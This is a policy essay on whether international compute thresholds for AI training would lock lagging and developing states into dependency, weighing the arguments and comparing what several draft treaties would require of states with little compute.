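# Do compute thresholds lock in dependency? States far from the AI frontier and limits on AI training

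## What a compute threshold is, and which states it would bind today

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies to an AI model or to the process that trains it. European Union law contains one, the United States had one until January 2025, and proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI usually include one. Only a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, can pay for training at the scale these rules cover. Those companies and their models make up the frontier, the most capable AI at a given time. Nearly every other country is a lagging state, a term used here without judgment for a country that has no developer near the frontier and too little computing hardware to train a comparable model.

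### Training compute and FLOP

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them by running data through the model repeatedly. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that AI chips use. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip performs it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP would take about 1,000 of these chips a year, and 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000. Chips rarely run at full speed in practice, so a developer would need more.

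Regulators would rather limit what a model can do, but a developer can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, warns that by then it might be too late. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and the company that supplies the chips can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Compute is also loosely related to ability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as its training compute grows, a pattern known as scaling laws, and models that make fewer such errors tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler add that compute tracks cost, so a compute threshold keeps the burden off small developers.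 This last property matters most for a lagging state, because the rule costs it nothing directly while nobody on its territory can afford a training run above the threshold.

Training compute is a rough stand-in for what a model can do, and it is getting rougher. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites an estimate that the compute needed falls about threefold per year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. Work done on a model after the main training run, such as fine-tuning it on chosen examples, can improve it as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points out in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that training models to reason through problems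 yields unusually large gains per FLOP, so a single compute total can understate what a model can do.

Heim and Koessler therefore advise using a threshold only as an "initial filter", which picks out models for closer inspection and leaves the choice of remedy to better tests. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the same advice and recommends a mechanism for updating the number. Regulators might lower it as compute needs fall, because smaller runs become as worrying as larger ones used to be, or raise it as computing gets cheaper, because more developers with modest means will otherwise cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. A threshold that binds a few rich companies today can therefore bind newcomers later,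 even if the number stays the same.

### Reporting duty, licence and cap

A threshold only sorts models or training runs. Its effect on a developer depends on the rule attached to it. The three main kinds of rule are a duty to notify an authority, a requirement to get the authority's permission, and a prohibition.

The two domestic thresholds are both reporting thresholds. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). In the United States, executive order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register 2023), until President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 (Federal Register 2025).

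In the EU, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it may argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Its other duties include testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers still don't need the Commission's consent to begin a training run. The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold as technology advances.

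A licence requires approval before training, and a cap forbids training above a set amount of compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's example agreement contains both. Developers would have to declare any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to an international body and get its approval in advance, and the body could pause the run. The agreement would forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP. This ceiling is low because, by the institute's estimates, a run of that size costs around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about four times as much compute. People could still use existing models, including those above the ceiling, and could use up to 10^23 FLOP to train them further. The institute says it is not committed to these figures.

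A lagging state's ability to catch up depends heavily on what the threshold triggers. A reporting duty adds some paperwork but leaves the state free to catch up. A licence requirement makes catching up depend on who grants the licence and on what grounds. A cap below the present frontier lets the owners of existing models keep models that no newcomer may build, though anyone can still download those whose owners have published the parameters (open-weight models).

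Domestic thresholds can also affect other states. The 2023 US order directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented their machines for very large training runs. It also set a hardware threshold, requiring owners to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. A hardware threshold applies however the machines are used, so it could affect a state that hosts data centres but trains no large models of its own.

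### The G77, China and the "Global South"

Developing countries do most of their negotiating at the UN through the Group of 77, or G77. The group says that 77 developing countries founded it on 15 June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva. It has kept its name, though it now has 134 members. It aims to voice its members' shared economic interests and increase their negotiating power. The chair rotates each year among Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, and Uruguay holds it in 2026.

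China usually speaks with the Group of 77, as "the G77 and China". According to an older version of Wikipedia's *Group of 77*, it supports the group and contributes money but does not regard itself as a member. In January 2026 the Group of 77 (2026) told a UN consultation, on behalf of its members and China, that global discussions on AI governance must come with finance, capacity-building (help with skills, institutions and infrastructure) and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries". China, however, is home to some of the world's leading AI companies. A compute threshold would bind it at once but perhaps never bind Malawi, a G77 member, so the group and China would find it hard to agree on where to set it.

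The same statement ends by invoking the "Global South", a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. The term has no membership list or agreed criteria. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates belong to the G77 and are richer per head than most European countries, while the group also includes most of the world's least developed states. Some lagging states are outside the Global South, such as Latvia and Iceland, which have no frontier developer. But Latvia, as an EU member, helps write the rules that foreign AI companies must follow to sell in Europe, and few African states have comparable influence.

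### Two new UN bodies

The UN has two bodies devoted to AI governance, and neither can set a threshold. The General Assembly set up both in one resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. States had agreed to create them a year earlier, in the Global Digital Compact. Neither body's remit covers military AI.

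The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country; they are currently Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines (United Nations, 2026). The Panel assesses existing research and issues one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It could therefore publish evidence on how well compute tracks risk or on which countries have the chips, but it could not, at least on a strict reading of that phrase, recommend that states adopt a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

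The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to all governments as well as to companies, researchers and civil society. Its mandate is to discuss, share experience and help close digital divides, and its formal output is a summary by the two co-chairs. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. In their summary, the co-chairs named gaps in computing power among the things that decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies condenses the summary to four points of convergence in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and limits on training are not among them.

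The next session will be in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations. It matters slightly more than the first because its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Lagging states that want a say on thresholds can raise the issue at the Dialogue, though it has no power to bind anyone.

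### The charge against thresholds

As of December 2026 no international agreement sets a compute threshold, though a growing number of groups are asking for limits of some kind. In the summer, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the means to pace, or deliberately slow, AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). In September the leaders of 20 states and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It mentions capability thresholds but no amount of compute. In October, Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU still wanted an international agreement on AI security, despite American resistance. At the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind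 all pleaded for strict limits on the same day, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

The objection to compute thresholds therefore concerns proposals. Critics argue that the states with the most influence over where a threshold is set would be those whose companies have already passed it or soon will. Those companies would keep their models, their chips and the income from both. A lagging state that later found the money and skills to train a large model would have to get a permit or stay under a ceiling, which the leaders never had to do. It would go on renting AI from abroad. Economists and diplomats call this dependency, meaning reliance on technology that others own, price and can withdraw, with little means of replacing it. The threshold would turn a gap in money and hardware into a legal one, and the law might stay in force after the reasons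 for it had gone.

Many governments could not afford to reach the AI frontier under any rules, because public debt leaves them little room for costly AI programmes, as the Center for Global Development argues in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*. If a state would have lagged anyway, a threshold is responsible only for any further lag it causes.

No state has ever been subject to an international compute threshold, so all the evidence on this question is indirect. Arguments about entrenchment depend on their premises, above all the premise about what lagging states would do without a treaty. The text of a draft agreement can establish what its drafters would require of a poor country, but it is almost no evidence of what governments would sign. Estimates of training compute go out of date quickly, since Heim and Koessler estimate that compute for the largest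 runs grows about fourfold a year. UN statements are bargaining positions, and a G77 text has to be acceptable to 134 countries and China. The January statement did not mention compute thresholds, which is neither consent nor objection.

The amount of aid that arrives matters more than the amount donors announce. Export controls on chips have had real effects, but governments imposed them on particular countries, whereas a compute threshold would apply the same number to everyone. Older treaties that bound states unequally have decades of results, but they covered technologies that differ from AI in ways that may matter a good deal. Bargaining theory can identify when a weak state has leverage, meaning that it can change an agreement's terms because others lose something if it stays out. Whether a given lagging state has leverage depends on its chips, electricity, market and vote.

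## The argument that thresholds entrench dependency, and the arguments against it

The argument that compute thresholds entrench dependency consists of five separate claims, and a government could accept some and reject others. They concern what the leaders keep, who will later fall under a fixed threshold, who may supply everyone else, who controls the chips, and who amends the rules. Most of the reasoning is older than AI. Economists have debated since at least the nineteenth century whether rich states write rules that hold poorer ones back, and their disagreements apply fairly well to compute.

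### Leaders keep what latecomers may not build

The claim about catching up applies above all to a cap. Its steps are:

1. The leading companies trained their best models before the cap took effect, and they may keep them.
2. Matching those models takes a training run larger than the cap allows.
3. Without the cap, some lagging states would in time have made such a run.
4. So the cap holds those states back for as long as it lasts.

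Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes a rule of this general kind. The complaint that such rules entrench dependency resembles a well-known older one about trade. In 1841 the economist Friedrich List wrote that a man who has reached the summit "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up" (quoted in Prospect's *Free trade fallacy*). He was describing Britain, which had built its industries behind tariffs and was then urging free trade on Germany and the United States. Chang (2002), in *Kicking Away the Ladder*, argues that almost all of today's rich countries used tariffs and subsidies to develop and now press poorer countries to do without them. The United States was the most protected economy in the world between its Civil War and the Second World War, and began pushing free trade on others once it had reached the top.

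Irwin (2004), in a review also headed *Kicking Away the Ladder*, was unpersuaded. The United States had high tariffs and grew fast, but it also had high literacy, secure property and a huge internal market, and Chang doesn't show which of these caused the growth. Chang also looks only at countries that succeeded, which Irwin compares to studying smoking only among people who lived long. Irwin thinks developing countries are still largely free to use such policies, because the main trade agreement, the GATT, lets governments protect chosen industries for the sake of development. Many did so in the 1950s and 1960s, with disappointing results.

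These objections are somewhat weaker for AI, because large training runs clearly helped to produce the leading models. A cap would also forbid outright what trade rules only restrict. But the ladder comparison fits badly in another respect. Britain had little further use for tariffs by the time it argued against them, whereas a cap would stop the leaders while they are still using larger runs to advance, and they are the ones with the money for the next run.

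A cap could therefore narrow the gap. In an invented example, the leader's largest model used 10^27 FLOP and the latecomer's used 10^24, a ratio of 1,000, and both increase their largest run fourfold a year. Without a cap, the ratio stays at 1,000. With a cap at 10^26, the leader builds nothing larger, the latecomer reaches the cap in a little over three years, and the ratio falls to 10, where it stays because the leader still has its old model. With the cap, a latecomer that made no progress would stay 1,000 times behind, but without it, the latecomer would fall four times further behind every year. The smallest possible ratio under a cap is the training compute of the largest existing model divided by the cap. A latecomer may eventually catch up if the cap equals the leader's largest run, but a cap far below that makes some gap permanent.

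But compute is only a proxy for capability, and better algorithms help everyone who works below the cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many known techniques researchers could still have discovered if regulators had limited the size of their runs or their hardware.

It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Under a fixed cap, a latecomer could build a somewhat better model each year and eventually overtake a leader's old one. But if regulators lower the cap as algorithms improve, latecomers stay at the level of ability the cap allowed on its first day, below the leaders' older models. The more carefully regulators maintain the cap for safety, the stronger this part of the argument becomes.

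The weakest step is the third, about what lagging states would have done without thresholds. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop that needs no treaty, in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and their money pays for more compute. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* puts GPT-4's training run at around $40 million and the whole project at over $100 million, and warns that such costs could pass $1 billion by 2027. Most lagging states were never going to spend that much, but India might. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) puts the Indian government's budget for shared AI computing at about $1.25 billion. A cap could therefore restrict India considerably without affecting Malawi, although the two negotiate in the same group.

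A state might also be better off with thresholds even if it loses its chance to catch up, because uncontrolled AI could harm countries that had no part in building it. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) describes six such harms: a harsher economy, deadlier wars, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, cultural subordination, and catastrophe caused by systems that don't share human values. The economic harm is the most concrete. Many poor countries sell cheap labour, and companies that can automate the work may move it back to their own countries.

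A cap would prevent only some of these harms, because existing models can already replace call-centre workers and write propaganda, and their owners would keep selling them. The argument for a cap is strongest for catastrophic harms, which would come mainly from models nobody has built yet and would spread beyond the country that built them.

### A fixed number reaches latecomers later

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold that binds only a few rich companies today will bind newcomers too, perhaps a mid-sized company in Brazil or Vietnam. A lagging state that signs today therefore accepts a rule that will begin to restrict it later, when it has the least say over the terms. How soon that happens depends on the threshold and the price of chips.

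Defenders reply that a high threshold exempts lagging states. This is true on the day they sign, but even before the exemption runs out, a state can be exempt from every AI rule and still have nothing to train a model with. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, published in 2026, cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. They call the countries with none a "Compute Desert". GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists economic growth in poorer countries and technological self-determination among the reasons for sharing AI's benefits, and an exemption alone provides neither.

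A fair reply is that a threshold exists to reduce danger, so it should not be faulted for failing to supply the means to build AI. The problem arises when negotiators offer the exemption as their answer to dependency, because an exemption cannot supply those means either.

Once a threshold does catch a latecomer, the case for applying it depends largely on which danger it is meant to prevent. With better algorithms, a run of 10^26 FLOP ten years from now should produce a more capable model than the same run today, so the safety case for the rule may grow stronger. Each additional model that nobody can control adds risk, whoever trains it, but another model adds little risk of misuse when criminals can already get a similar one. Critics can accept the point about control and still ask why the leaders' older models should escape the rule. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from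 the website If Anyone Builds It, would presume that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. Under a fixed limit, a newcomer could face that presumption for a run the leaders had made years before.

Regulators could define the threshold as a share of the largest run to date, which would exempt latecomers as long as they stayed far behind. But regulators would have to accept that exempt runs grow more dangerous as algorithms improve. I see no threshold that would both track danger and always exempt latecomers.

 

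Being caught costs a newcomer little under a reporting duty and most under a cap.

### A few approved suppliers

If training above the threshold requires a licence, only rich companies with strong security can meet the licence conditions, and buyers elsewhere have no substitute for what those companies sell, then everyone else rents from the licence-holders on their terms.

Dependency theorists in Latin America described something close to this half a century ago. Dos Santos (1970), in *The Structure of Dependence*, called a country dependent when its economy can expand only as a reflection of another's expansion, while the dominant economy can grow by itself. Colonial trade monopolies had produced one form of dependence, and foreign investment in mines and plantations had produced another. A third, based on technology, emerged after the Second World War. Foreign companies held the patents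 on industrial machinery and seldom sold it as ordinary merchandise. They charged royalties, or they brought the machines in as their own investments and sent the profits home. By his calculation, $2.70 left Latin America between 1946 and 1967 for every new dollar that American companies invested there.

Renting a model over the internet resembles the royalty arrangement, because the customer gets the output but never the machine. The parallel needs care, since *Consumption of Dependency Theory in the United States* criticizes foreign readers for turning a body of critical historical studies into a simple myth. Dos Santos allowed that the leader's growth can benefit the dependent country, at least in the short run, so a state could gain a great deal from rented AI and still be dependent in his sense.

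The market is already concentrated, and a licence would add a legal barrier to the financial one. Companies sometimes overcome financial barriers. In January 2025, according to The Cairo Review, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched earlier ones from OpenAI. Under a strict licensing system, a company like that would have needed permission first.

The 2025 proposal *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes much further. It describes a US-led project of allied governments and companies that would get the most advanced chips first, and perhaps exclusively. Licensed organisations in participating countries could have the chips after the project had trained its model on them. The intended benefits are better security than private companies can offer and less of an arms race. Some people who want strict limits oppose such exemptions on safety grounds.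 In the forum discussion *International treaty for global compute caps*, one participant objects to letting a multinational consortium exceed the cap, arguing that nobody knows how to build such systems safely, whoever is in charge.

A licence can also work in the customer's favour, because the authority that grants it can attach conditions that an unlicensed monopolist would not face, such as service to every country at published prices. The draft treaty in that discussion contains a weaker version of this idea, a promise to collaborate in good faith so that AI's benefits reach the whole world, but a lagging state would want a commitment it could measure.

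Lagging states may not need frontier training. Much of AI's value for development may come from adapting open-weight models to local languages, farming advice or court records. Ereli advises middle powers to stop trying to do everything themselves and instead build clusters for running models, along with specialised models for local law and language. *An Open Door*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, looks at how open models could lower the barrier to entry for developing countries, and Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* treats open access as a practical way for them to also take part in AI safety. If these arguments are right, a lagging state loses little from a threshold set far above the compute these uses need.

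That conclusion depends on a steady supply of new open models. If licences forbid developers to publish parameters, people who adapt models will be left with ageing ones. Even open models often run on proprietary infrastructure, as a joint civil-society statement published in July by CIPESA (2026), an African digital-policy organisation, points out. Last year's model is probably good enough for a ministry of agriculture, but a ministry of defence may benefit from having the best one available. *AI-enabled coups will happen first in developing countries*, a forum post, warns that countries locked in to American or Chinese models could give up control over strategic capabilities.

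### Control of the chips

A threshold has little effect unless somebody can find large training runs and stop the forbidden ones. The practical way to do both is through the chips. *LLM Harms* (2025), quoting policy researchers, describes them as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A few states control the supply of these chips and the places where most of them are located. Enforcement would therefore give those states power over the others, and they could use that power for purposes unrelated to safety.

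Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how such a hold arises. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, and this pattern is hard to undo. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, a state needs suitable domestic institutions as well as a hub on its territory. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies had the legal means to do both. On the internet, the United States could watch but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be excluded.

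Compute fits the theory quite well. About 75% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers was in the United States, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). American export controls on AI chips, in force since October 2022, show that Washington has the legal means to deny other countries access. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* describes a January 2025 rule that would have rationed chips to about 150 countries through a small set of approved American companies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

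Every bank message passes through the hub, but a chip passes through only once, and the seller cannot take it back. Access to a model in someone else's cloud can end in an afternoon, so suppliers have a stronger hold over states that rent computing than over states that own data centres. Enforcing a limit on hardware could change this. Proposed methods include a central chip registry and chips that verify their own location, which would let the hub track a chip throughout its life.

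The obvious reply is that Washington already has this power without a treaty. An agreement could put that power under rules, for instance by requiring chip-exporting states to supply any member that complies. A lagging state should then compare the treaty with today's unilateral controls, and the treaty might well be better, though much would depend on its text. The Cairo Review warns that governments can easily turn powers acquired in the name of security to economic coercion. Heavy use of these powers also has drawbacks for the state using them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicts that middle-tier countries won't accept permanent subordination, and that some may jointly build a modest set of AI tools outside American control. That would reduce American leverage and weaken the threshold.

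Licences and caps require both monitoring and exclusion. A reporting duty requires only monitoring, so it raises the worry about dependency in a milder form.

### Who writes the later rules

Someone has to maintain a compute threshold by deciding when to change it, what counts as a single training run and whether to include later fine-tuning in the total. The companies and governments with experience of very large runs hold most of the data for these decisions, and states that arrive later find the definitions already in place. Whoever sets the first threshold will therefore probably shape the rules that follow.

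In the late 1980s Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, called this structural power, the ability to set the framework within which other states have to choose, often without their noticing it. She distinguished it from relational power, the ability to make another state do something. She found structural power in security, production, finance and knowledge, and Ereli argues that compute is becoming the material base of all four. Definitions are a less visible form of structural power. For example, a rule that counts only the compute used in the main training run favours companies that already own a large model and can improve it afterwards.

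Other treaties give lagging states some hope. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) describes how India argued at the 2015 Paris climate conference that poorer countries needed room to grow. The agreement asks developed countries to take the lead in cutting emissions and only encourages the others to move towards the same targets. The paper also discusses drug patents. The 1994 TRIPS agreement required countries to grant patents of at least 20 years, and during the AIDS epidemic African states led a campaign to loosen it. In 2001 trade ministers in Doha confirmed that governments could license cheaper copies of patented medicines, and a 2003 decision let countries without drug factories import them.

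So states can bend a rule they did not write, though it took seven years and an epidemic, and the patents survived. The climate example may also transfer badly, because a tonne of carbon from India adds a little to a shared problem, whereas one sufficiently dangerous model could cause a catastrophe by itself. That makes a looser training limit for poorer countries harder to defend than a looser emissions target. Asking the leading countries to pay more is easier. The statement that CIPESA published takes roughly this line, applying the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to AI and asking for money for infrastructure in the South. It also calls for a worldwide moratorium on AI uses that pose a high risk to human rights, so its signatories aren't against limits as such.

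Shared institutions can reproduce the problem on a smaller scale. Connerly (2026), in *Compute as Power*, reports from a conference at Duke University that pooled computing might do little to reduce inequality if the largest contributors decide who can use it.

### What evidence could settle

If the leaders keep models above a cap that nobody raises, some gap in training compute remains by simple arithmetic. Whether the gap matters is an empirical question, as are most of the other claims. The claim about catching up needs evidence that particular lagging states have the money, chips and staff for runs above the proposed threshold. It also needs measurements of how fast the compute required for a given ability is falling. Price trends can indicate when a fixed threshold will start to restrict newcomers. To test the claim about suppliers, researchers could give the same clinics or schools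 an adapted open-weight model and a leading commercial one and compare the results over a year or two. If the open-weight model does nearly as well, a licence on frontier training does those users little harm. The claims about chips and later rules need historical evidence on how governments have used such control and how often outsiders have managed to amend treaties.

Evidence cannot settle whether a lasting gap would be unjust. The Cairo Review sets out three philosophical arguments against American chip restrictions, which are that trade should bring fair gains to everyone who takes part, that coercive rules must be justifiable to the people they bind, and that countries that depend on one another owe each other a fair distribution of essential resources. A treaty that states join freely is less open to the charge of coercion than a unilateral export ban, as long as a state that refuses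 to sign doesn't lose its chips. The argument from fair gains applies to both, and under it the leaders would have reason to offer something in return for the limit.

The table assumes a threshold above anything a lagging state can train today.

| Claim | Reporting duty | Licence | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latecomers cannot catch up | No | Only if the authority turns newcomers away | Yes, if it is below the leaders' existing models and the state could have paid for a larger run |
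| A fixed number catches latecomers later | Yes, at little cost | Yes, at a cost that depends on the grounds for approval | Yes, at the highest cost |
| Everyone depends on a few suppliers | No | Yes, except where open-weight models are good enough | Partly, since no new supplier can pass the cap |
| Control of chips gives power over others | Mildly, through information | Yes | Yes |
| The first authors write the later rules | Yes, through definitions | Yes, through the conditions for approval | Yes, through each change to the number |

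## What draft agreements would require of states with little compute

Draft agreements differ in how much their compute thresholds would require of states with little compute. Some set the threshold far above what such a state could reach, while others set it low enough to cover a university laboratory in a country with no AI industry. Non-profits and researchers wrote the drafts, and none has been negotiated.

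Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for policing an agreement. Among the proposals that name a cap, the caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. A state with little compute also needs to know whom the rules bind when the agreement takes effect, who can change the cap, who holds the chips, what it would receive, and what happens to it if it stays out.

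### A 2023 treaty that covered existing models

Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap would require states to ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who developed or used a system between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits.

The ban covers possessing and using these systems as well as building them. The leading companies would have to give up their best models, so the complaint that leaders keep what latecomers may not build doesn't apply. But a lagging state would lose the same models, including open-weight ones such as DeepSeek-R1. The lower threshold, 10^21 FLOP, would also burden states from the start, because even a poor government would need a regulator able to check the hospitals and banks that used models above it.

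All members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. The text has no voting rule and leaves later adjustments to an agency that states have yet to create. Members would report their large concentrations of chips but keep them, and in return they would get a promise of good-faith work on spreading AI's benefits. A member could leave on six months' notice. The treaty contains no trade restrictions on states that stay out, which spares them economic pressure but leaves few ways to stop an outsider determined to exceed the cap.

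### Two states on the council

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's example agreement also forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but it is far more detailed, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt work towards AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they think the halt might need to last decades.

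The ban would hurt the leading companies most, and the drafters accept that the United States would give up its lead. But the agreement also regulates any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. That is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short version of the agreement. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach the level at which training is banned.

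A country with one good university cluster would have duties from the first day. Within 120 days it would have to find every cluster above the limit, move the chips into facilities open to international monitoring, and submit a register of their types and locations, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and need approval to move any chips. Inspectors should be able to reach each site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The commentary mentions the option of starting with the largest data centres, which would give poorer countries more time, but the article itself sets the same deadline for every country and provides no money to help them meet it.

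Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, and either could refuse. A laboratory in Nairobi that wanted to train a Swahili model on 16 H100s for a fortnight would have to report all its code and data, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for both inspectors to sign. The technical body that runs the agreement could ease the rules for safe uses such as medical technology, unless the United States or China vetoed the exception. Smaller runs would need no permission, which would leave some room to adapt existing models to local needs.

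The same two governments would control the threshold. They would make up the Executive Council, "initially and perhaps ultimately" in MIRI's words. The council would act by consensus, and either government could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold alone, but only for thirty days. Amendments to the agreement would take effect once the council agreed on them. Other members could recommend changes, but the council would not have to adopt them. They could also attend a review conference every three years and would have a representative in the division that oversees limits on research.

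Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that no agreement can work without both powers and that a small council can react quickly. They expect that other states with significant power or leverage over AI development might join it. The consensus rule gives outsiders some protection, since neither power could raise the cap for its own companies unless the other agreed. Only council members would pay for the regular budget, so a lagging state outside the council would not have to contribute, but it also could not vote on the council's decisions.

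Owners would keep legal title to their chips, but a laboratory with a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely. If inspectors could not verify what chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The verification methods may also include a way for the council to disable chips remotely. A government that had bought chips to avoid depending on a foreign cloud could end up in much the same position as a cloud customer.

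The limits on research matter to a lagging state because better algorithms are its main way to improve models below a compute cap. Article VIII restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose models or sharply reduce the compute they need. It also restricts the design of more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The drafters argue that if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, ordinary home computers will eventually become dangerous, and no decent government would want to monitor those. Applied research, such as work in medicine or climate modelling, would stay legal.

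In exchange, a lagging state could keep using existing models and buying AI chips, since chip sales between members would be presumed approved. The council would have to approve each transfer of chipmaking equipment. The commentary suggests offering security and access to AI infrastructure to encourage states to join, but no article requires anyone to provide either. If the drafters are right about the danger, the largest benefit is survival, but every country would share in that whether it signed or not, so the agreement relies on the supply of chips to make joining worthwhile.

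A state that stayed out would find AI chips and chip-making equipment very hard to buy, because members would by default refuse to sell them to non-members. Members would also need authorisation to sell it other chips made with a process of 28 nanometres or finer, including smartphone processors. It could still rent computing in member countries, under monitoring, but the drafters say members could cut off that access and even access to AI models over the internet. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found limits on outsiders' use of the cloud only in this one.

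Members could also act against any state, inside or outside the agreement, on credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. Sanctions and visa bans would normally come first, and sabotage or strikes on data centres would be a last resort. The agreement presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a country outside it could risk attack for a run no larger than GPT-4's, even though GPT-4's owner would keep that model.

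Leaving would also be difficult. A member would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, either put its large clusters under the council's control or destroy them. The drafters acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal clauses they could readily find in older treaties. The agreement has no end date. A fixed-term limit would suit a lagging state better, because the state could bargain again when the term ended.

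### The same numbers with more voters

Another version of the agreement, on the website If Anyone Builds It, keeps the thresholds but changes who governs them. Every member would have one vote in a conference that decides overall policy and adopts the budget. A 15-seat council would oversee the technical staff. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the conference would elect ten other members, spread fairly among the regions, for two-year terms.

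A simple majority of the council could change the thresholds, and no member would have a veto. With all 15 members voting, a majority is eight, so the ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones. Some elected seats would presumably go to lagging states, although the draft leaves the details to an annex. Any member could propose an amendment to the main text, but it would need the support of a third of the members to be considered, and a single objection would then defeat it.

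The Nairobi laboratory would deal with an international agency instead of two foreign governments. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the laboratory could go ahead, though the agency could extend that period as often as it liked. The agency would keep details of the run to itself unless it found a violation, whereas the technical body in the two-power version would share them with Washington and Beijing.

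Lagging states would have votes and, like all members, would pay contributions on a scale derived from UN dues. The draft also invites voluntary contributions for capacity-building, including beneficial uses of safe AI. These voluntary contributions are the only funding for poorer members in either version.

The wider vote does not change the deadlines for registering chips, the barriers to sales outside the agreement, the threat of force or the loss of chips on leaving. It therefore addresses the complaint about who writes the later rules but does little about the others. It also makes the two countries whose participation matters most harder to persuade, because smaller states could together outvote both of them on the threshold.

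### A high threshold and a promise of access

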